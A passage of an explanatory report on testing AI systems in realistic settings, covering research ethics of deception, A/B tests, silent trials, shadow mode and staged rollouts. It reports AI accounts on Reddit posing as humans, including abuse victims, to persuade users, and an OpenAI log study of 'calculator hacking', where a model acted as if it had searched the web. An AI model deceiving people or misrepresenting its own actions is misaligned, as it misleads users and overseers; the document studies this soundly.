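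After the moderators complained, the committee formally warned the lead researcher. It said that it could not prevent publication, that the risks were minimal and that the insights were important. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The researchers apologised and decided not to publish. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university later said that the lead researcher had left before the study began, so responsibility lay with the researchers. The committee plans stricter reviews and will consult online communities before such experiments.

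### Whether the deception was necessary

The Zurich researchers argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules and that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. This is a reasonable defence of not marking each comment as AI-written, but it does not explain why they could not ask the moderators first or why the accounts had to pose as victims of abuse.

Critics pointed to other ways of studying the question. OpenAI had used material from the same forum but recruited testers to evaluate it, according to Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded*. That avoids manipulating unsuspecting people, but rating an argument is different from having your own opinion challenged.

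Researchers can also hide an AI's aim while telling participants that it is an AI. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, assigned some of 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, their attitudes had shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single openly persuasive conversation. The experiment tested hidden persuasion over a long period without intruding on a community, but it cannot show what an AI could achieve by posing as a person.

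Some deception may be unavoidable. Swissinfo quotes Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, who study misinformation, as saying that people may behave differently when they know that what they see could be misleading. They say researchers should still tell people they are taking part in research, get their consent to use the data and take steps to avoid harming them. AlphaStar's trial comes close to meeting these conditions. Cicero's is borderline, because a general notice is easy to miss, and the Reddit experiment clearly fell short.

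Debriefing, in which researchers explain the deception afterwards, can correct a false belief and let people withdraw their data. But it cannot give them back the choice of whether to take part, and it may not reach everyone who read an AI's comments. The harm can also extend beyond the people deceived. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), asked whether members of the forum would still trust that they were not talking to bots.

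Deception can harm later studies too. Collins explains that experimental economists have a strong norm against telling participants anything false, and some of their journals reject papers for it without review. One reason is that people who discover they were deceived will be less trusting in the next experiment. The risk is greater now that the same people take part in many online studies.

Researchers in human-computer interaction have no such norm. Collins cites an experiment in which researchers told participants that an AI was 85 per cent accurate, although it was 70.8 per cent accurate on the full training data. Psychologists also often use deception and argue that many experiments require it.

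Economists generally accept withholding information from participants, who can rarely know everything about a study. By that standard, a trial need not say whether participants are dealing with an AI, but it may not tell them that an AI is human. This distinction makes particular sense for AI trials because each false "your partner is human" gives people a reason to doubt the next true one, which makes good comparisons with humans harder to run. But participants can also feel deceived when a trial says nothing, especially if the researchers add something like a fake waiting room.

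### Agreeing to possible deception in advance

As a compromise, researchers can ask participants to consent in advance to possible deception. They can ask days or weeks before the trial, so the request does not reveal which partner is a bot. Participants agree, as AlphaStar's opponents did, that they may meet an AI without being told when. They learn the truth at the end.

People who read "Some of your partners may be AIs" in a consent form know what they are agreeing to, but are also on the lookout for bots. A vaguer warning, such as "Some information may be incomplete or false until the study ends", gives less away but makes their consent less meaningful. Researchers could measure how much suspicion the more specific wording adds by randomly assigning recruited participants to one wording or the other and comparing how often they mistake human partners for AIs.

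Making AI partners rare would reduce participants' suspicion, but researchers would need many more participants to study the AI. A long delay between consent and the trial also helps, though people who have forgotten what they agreed to may feel tricked. The people who refuse to take part may be those who would react most strongly to an AI, so the results may not apply to them.

In a community such as r/changemyview, researchers would also need the moderators' agreement, because other members read and join the discussions. The moderators told Retraction Watch they were happy to help researchers who approached them first. They would have turned down this study, though, so the researchers would have had to set up a separate forum for volunteers. Those volunteers may be more suspicious than ordinary Reddit users, so the results would probably be less realistic.

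Consent also has to cover what the AI will do. Someone who agrees to play a game against an unidentified AI has not agreed to hear it invent a history of sexual abuse. Consent doesn't automatically exempt a company from disclosure laws either, so a business that wants to test a hidden bot on its customers has to check those laws separately.

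## Naturalistic deployment and shadow mode

People who agree to take part in a study know they are in one, even when researchers hide the AI from them. Naturalistic deployment mostly avoids this problem because researchers observe people who are using the system for their own reasons, such as getting a refund from a shop. NIST's field testers, by contrast, were given set tasks and knew they were in a test.

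In a naturalistic deployment, people are as aware that they are dealing with an AI as they would be in ordinary life, so researchers don't have to reproduce that awareness or estimate how many people know. But researchers lose control over who takes part and can rarely ask people what they believed. They also need a way to find out what would have happened without the AI.

Employees are a partial exception, because a nurse or call-centre worker who uses a new tool every day may well know that managers are measuring the results.

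### Randomised tests in ordinary use

In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns people to one of two versions of a service and compares the results. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a four-week test in early 2024 of an AI assistant that suggested replies to Alibaba's customer service staff. The test covered 5,940 employees with less than a year's experience, who handled about 2.56 million chats. Alibaba randomly chose which employees got the assistant and did not change how it assigned customers to employees, so both groups should have dealt with similar customers.

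These customers had asked for and reached a human employee, and only the employee saw the AI's suggestions. The test can therefore show how an AI changes the work of people who know they are using it, but not how customers react to an AI. Many A/B tests have this limit. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports experiments with seven AI tools in online retail. Most of the tools ran in the background, where shoppers were unlikely to notice them. The main exception was a chatbot that answered questions before a purchase.

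In a second Alibaba test, described in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), an AI agent handled suitable chats itself while an employee supervised. The test lasted 17 days in August 2024 and covered 647 employees and 680,676 chats. Employees were paid for suitable chats whether or not the AI handled them. If a company paid less for supervised chats, its staff might be less willing to leave them to the AI.

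Customers left about 390,000 ratings in the first test, or roughly 15 for every 100 chats. Those who leave a rating may be unusually pleased or annoyed. If the AI changes which customers leave ratings, the average rating can change even though the service is no better or worse.

Both tests were also short, and Alibaba gave the AI to all its staff the day after each one ended. That left no comparison group, so it would be hard to tell whether a later change came from the AI, new staff habits or the time of year. Withholding the AI from a small random group for a few more months would help separate these causes.

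Another weakness is that the two groups can affect each other. If shoppers with an AI tool buy more of certain products, those products may rise in the search results that everyone sees. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* mentions this risk and the chance that shoppers with the tool tell others what they learned.

### Introducing a system site by site

Some systems change how a whole hospital or shop works, so it makes little sense to give them to only some employees. An organisation can instead introduce the system at one site after another and use the sites still waiting as a comparison. If it chooses the order at random, this is a stepped-wedge trial. The recent review *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* suggests this design as one option for software that identifies anatomy during gallbladder surgery. Surgeons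 rarely cause major bile duct injuries, so a trial would probably need many hospitals and a long follow-up to show that the software prevents them.

Sites still waiting for the AI show what would have changed without it. Suppose, with invented figures, that errors fall from 20 to 17 per 100 visits at a clinic that gets an AI in February, and from 20 to 19 at clinics that are still waiting. The AI's estimated effect is a reduction of 2 errors per 100 visits, because errors would probably have fallen by 1 anyway.

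This estimate is unreliable if the most eager sites get the AI first, since their staff may have been improving faster before it arrived. Staff at the waiting sites may also hear about the AI and change how they work before they get it. Reactions can also change with experience. If staff ignore the AI in their first month and rely on it by their sixth, an average over all sites and months won't be accurate for either period.

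### Usage logs

Companies can also study records of ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used an AI grader to count 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. One was "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. GPT-5.4 did this in about 35 of every 100,000 replies. Red-teaming cannot measure how often a model fails in ordinary use.

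The rate applies only to users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues also left out business accounts, conversations with attachments and "temporary chats". People may choose a temporary chat because the subject is sensitive, so the logs could omit some of the conversations that matter most.

Privacy also prevents outside researchers from seeing most logs. WildChat is a public alternative, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose contributors got free access in return for letting researchers publish their conversations. Contributors knew they were being recorded, which reintroduces some study awareness. Forecasts of misbehaviour based on WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent private logs. Individual forecasts can be much further off. In another analysis, OpenAI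 found that 95 per cent of WildChat predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate.

The ways people use a model also change over time. Williams and colleagues found that, for a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during the life of one model than between that model and the next. OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this variation, but new uses and seasonal patterns, such as school terms, could have a similar effect.

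A deployment log has no comparison group unless somebody creates one. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) review trial designs for medical AI in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*. They treat tracking patients' outcomes after launch as a useful warning system that cannot establish whether the AI caused a change.

### The same readers in the clinic and in a test

Researchers have compared how the same radiologists read the same breast X-rays at work and in a study, with mixed results. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine radiologists reread X-rays they had already assessed in the clinic, along with others that were new to them. They performed significantly better in the clinic and differed less from one another there.

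In *Screening Mammography*, Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) gave ten expert readers in Australia 200 examinations each that the reader had previously reported on. The readers tended to do better in the test than in the clinic. Three scored significantly higher in at least one test, and none scored significantly lower. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the test readings agreed with the clinical ones at 0.69 to 0.73. Much of the disagreement was probably ordinary inconsistency, since five other experts who read one set twice under identical conditions reached only 0.77.

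Soh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies favoured the clinic because readers there had extra help, such as additional images or computer-aided diagnosis. Their own selection of cases may have favoured the test. They aimed to give each reader ten cancers the reader had caught in the clinic and ten the reader had missed, which fixed the clinical detection rate at about half. A reader who normally catches most cancers would probably do better on the test even if nothing else had changed.

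Neither study isolates the effect of radiologists knowing that they are in a test and that no patient depends on their answer. Together, though, the studies suggest that researchers cannot assume laboratory results for an AI assistant used by radiologists will hold in the clinic, or predict the direction of the error.

### Shadow mode in a car

Naturalistic deployment exposes people to a system that may be dangerous. Shadow mode avoids this by running the system on live inputs without letting it act. In a car, it works like this:

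1. A human drives as usual while the car's cameras and other sensors feed the automated driving software.
2. The software continuously works out how it would steer, brake and accelerate, but has no connection to the controls.
3. A computer records these decisions next to what the human did.
4. Engineers examine the disagreements and improve the software.

The research car described in *EDGAR* (2023) has a mode of this kind, in which the sensors and computers are on but electronically separated from the controls. *Towards Knowledge-driven Autonomous Driving* (2023) explains that developers can also use the human driver's decisions as training examples. This treats the driver's choice as the right answer, although the software's choice may sometimes have been just as good.

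### A merge that the software would have handled differently

A human driver might be joining a motorway at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) when a van in the lane is 30 metres behind and doing 25 metres per second. The driver slows down and lets the van pass, but the shadow software would have pulled out in front of it.

The recording shows the van continuing at a steady speed. If engineers replay it with the software's car in the lane at 20 metres per second, the van hits the car after six seconds because the recorded van never brakes. A real driver might have braked, and even gentle braking (by 1 metre per second every second) after a one-second delay would have kept the van at least 12.5 metres from the car. But a driver who accelerated at the same rate to keep the car out would have hit it after about 4.7 seconds if neither gave way.

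The recording is compatible with all of these outcomes because it shows only how the van driver reacted to a car that yielded.

In general, recorded reactions are evidence only up to the first point where the system's action would have differed from what was recorded. After that, everyone in the recording is responding to events that would not have happened had the system been acting. Shadow mode therefore measures the system's decisions but not human reactions to the AI.

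Even before that point, the van driver is reacting to a car with a human at the wheel, and might react differently to one they recognised as an autonomous vehicle.

Two drivers never brake at the same instant, so engineers have to decide how large a difference counts. The limit should depend on what other people would notice. A tenth of a second may not matter on an empty road, but it could decide who goes first at a crowded junction.

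The longer a recording is, the more likely it is to contain reactions that no longer count. If the software would act differently at 2 per cent of decisions, and each decision is independent of the others, the chance of no difference in 50 decisions is 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 36 per cent. Almost two thirds of recordings of that length would therefore contain some reactions that no longer count.

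The rule doesn't affect measurements that are independent of the action. Engineers can still check whether the software detected the van and estimated its speed correctly.

### Silent trials in hospitals

A silent trial is the medical version of shadow mode. The AI analyses real patients as they arrive, but the doctors treating them don't see its output. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a silent trial of an AI that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery.

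Researchers first tested the AI on older kidney images held back from training. It scored an AUROC of 0.90, meaning that if one randomly chosen kidney needed surgery and another did not, the AI would rate the first as riskier 90 per cent of the time. Then, from August to December 2020, a separate research team ran the AI on new patients while doctors treated them as usual. Its AUROC fell to 0.50, no better than chance, and it classified every kidney as needing surgery.

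The main cause was a change in file format, although the researchers had suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than those in the original data. The original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Converting them raised the score to 0.85, and a retrained version reached 0.91 in a second silent trial. The fault harmed nobody because no doctor had acted on the predictions.

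The second trial also shows a limit of this kind of evidence. The AI flagged 97 per cent of the 75 kidneys that needed surgery, but also about 46 per cent of the 636 that didn't, so roughly four out of five flagged kidneys were false alarms. Doctors might learn to ignore such warnings, or order more tests to be safe, but the trial could not show which. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review, similarly says that silent use can test accuracy, speed and technical failures on incoming cases, but cannot directly show that an AI reduces anyone's workload.

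Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as needing surgery if surgeons decided to operate. The AI's score therefore measured agreement with the surgeons. If the AI had flagged a child whom the surgeons wrongly left untreated, that would have counted as an error by the AI. The surgeons didn't see the predictions, which mattered because the warnings could have led them to operate on more of the flagged children, making the AI seem more accurate than it was.

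The opposite can happen when doctors use predictions to prevent harm. Fosset and colleagues give the example of an AI that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat the flagged patients early, and more of them survive. If developers then retrain the AI on these patients, it may learn that the warning signs are harmless.

### Replaying conversations and simulating reactions

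Two chatbots almost never word a reply the same way, so a new model will usually depart from a recorded conversation at its first reply. Williams and colleagues therefore cut a real conversation off after one of the user's messages, have a new model write the next reply, and grade only that reply. This way, they don't need to know how the user would have answered it. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company has started using this method before releasing models.

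When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, with a predicted rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies and an actual rate of 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test software and the real product.

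Users wrote these messages in reply to an older model and might have answered the new one differently. This seems to have made fairly little difference. Without the software differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. However, users knew they were talking to an AI in both cases, and the two models were closely related. The result is weak evidence about replaying conversations between customers and human staff, since people write differently to a chatbot.

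To remove the first difference, researchers have to simulate people's reactions. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (2021) describes how this works for cars. At each time step, the simulator takes the tested car's action, updates the positions of all road users and sends the car new sensor data, which its software uses to choose the next action. This allows the simulated van to brake when the car pulls out.

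Whether a simulated van brakes depends on the model of its driver, which researchers must fit to data. They could use recordings of human drivers pulling out in front of vans, but this would make the simulated van drivers too accommodating. People tend to pull out when they expect the van to let them in, perhaps because it has already slowed down. *AI as an intervention* recommends a related approach for medicine, off-policy evaluation, which uses past cases to estimate what would have happened if doctors had decided differently.

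The data also need to come from people who have the same beliefs about whether a car is automated as future road users will have. If researchers fit a model only to traffic between humans, they assume that people treat a car they recognise as an AV like any other, but drivers left smaller gaps when they cut in front of Waymo's cars than when they cut in front of human drivers. Similarly, if customers will be told that a new chatbot is a chatbot, researchers should fit simulated customers to chatbot conversations in which customers knew this too. Ideally, the system would sometimes choose at random between two safe actions, so that researchers can compare reactions to each in similar situations. They should then test the model on encounters they did not use to build it.

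Realistic simulation is easier when no human is involved, because a software command usually returns the same result whoever runs it, while a customer's answer may depend on who seems to be asking. Williams and colleagues used an AI to imitate the responses of software tools, such as the results of running a command. When it had access to the original code and other aids, another AI could not tell its imitations from real sessions.

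Researchers cannot simulate people's reactions to the AI well until they have data on those reactions. Simulation can rule out obviously bad designs beforehand, but someone eventually has to let the AI act to collect that data.

### From shadow mode to a randomised rollout

Developers can do this in stages, exposing more people as they learn more.

| Stage | What people encounter | What it can answer | What it leaves open |
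|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | A human's decisions | Does the system work on live inputs, and where would it act differently? | How people react to its actions |
| Limited release | The AI, at a few sites | Do people ignore, misunderstand or exploit it? Is it safe enough to continue? | How much of any change it caused |
| Randomised rollout | The AI or the usual service, by chance | How much does it change results, including through people's reactions? | Rare harms, other settings and later habits |

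Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, combined parts of this sequence when it introduced AI Consult. The tool checks clinicians' notes during a visit and shows a red alert for serious problems. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda began with a version that gave feedback only on request. An audit of 100 cases found no unsafe advice, but clinicians used the tool in only about 60 per cent of visits. Penda then built a version that ran automatically.

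In January 2025, Penda gave this version to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the tool ran in shadow mode, so Penda could see which alerts those clinicians would have received and compare how often visits in each group ended with a serious problem unresolved.

In the first month, this happened only slightly less often among clinicians who saw the alerts, although Penda judged the alerts to be generally good. A silent trial would have confirmed their quality without revealing that clinicians were ignoring them. Live use also showed that the tool often responded too slowly to be useful when many clinicians used it at once.

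Penda fixed the delays, coached clinicians and told each of them how they compared with their colleagues. Clinicians then acted on more of the alerts. They also learned to avoid triggering them, and the share of visits that initially triggered a red alert fell from 45 to 35 per cent over the study. Independent physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, reviewed a sample of 5,666 visits. They found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors in the group with AI. In follow-up calls, 3.8 per cent of that group's patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

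Only the clinicians with AI Consult received the coaching and the personal scores, so the trial measured the combined effect of the tool and the supervision. That comparison suits Penda if it keeps both, but a clinic that bought only the software might see a smaller benefit. The physicians also judged each visit from the written record, so some of the improvement could reflect fuller notes rather than better care.

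There is still little published evidence from live use. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, searched four databases up to February 2026 and found only 18 studies that examined medical AI after its development. Few of these monitored a system in live use, and those that did were mostly from radiology and high-income countries.

A randomised rollout of AVs has to cover whole areas. A pedestrian who learns from one robotaxi that it always brakes will probably expect the same of the next, so comparing individual cars on the same streets would miss part of the effect. An operator could start in randomly chosen districts and compare them with the remaining districts over a year.

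The software will probably change during that year. Fosset and colleagues warn that a medical AI can be out of date by the time a conventional trial ends. The operator can run each new version in shadow mode, silently beside the current one, and count how often their decisions differ. If they differ at one merge in 10,000, what the operator has learned about other drivers' reactions probably still applies, but if they differ at one in ten, the operator needs to observe those reactions again.
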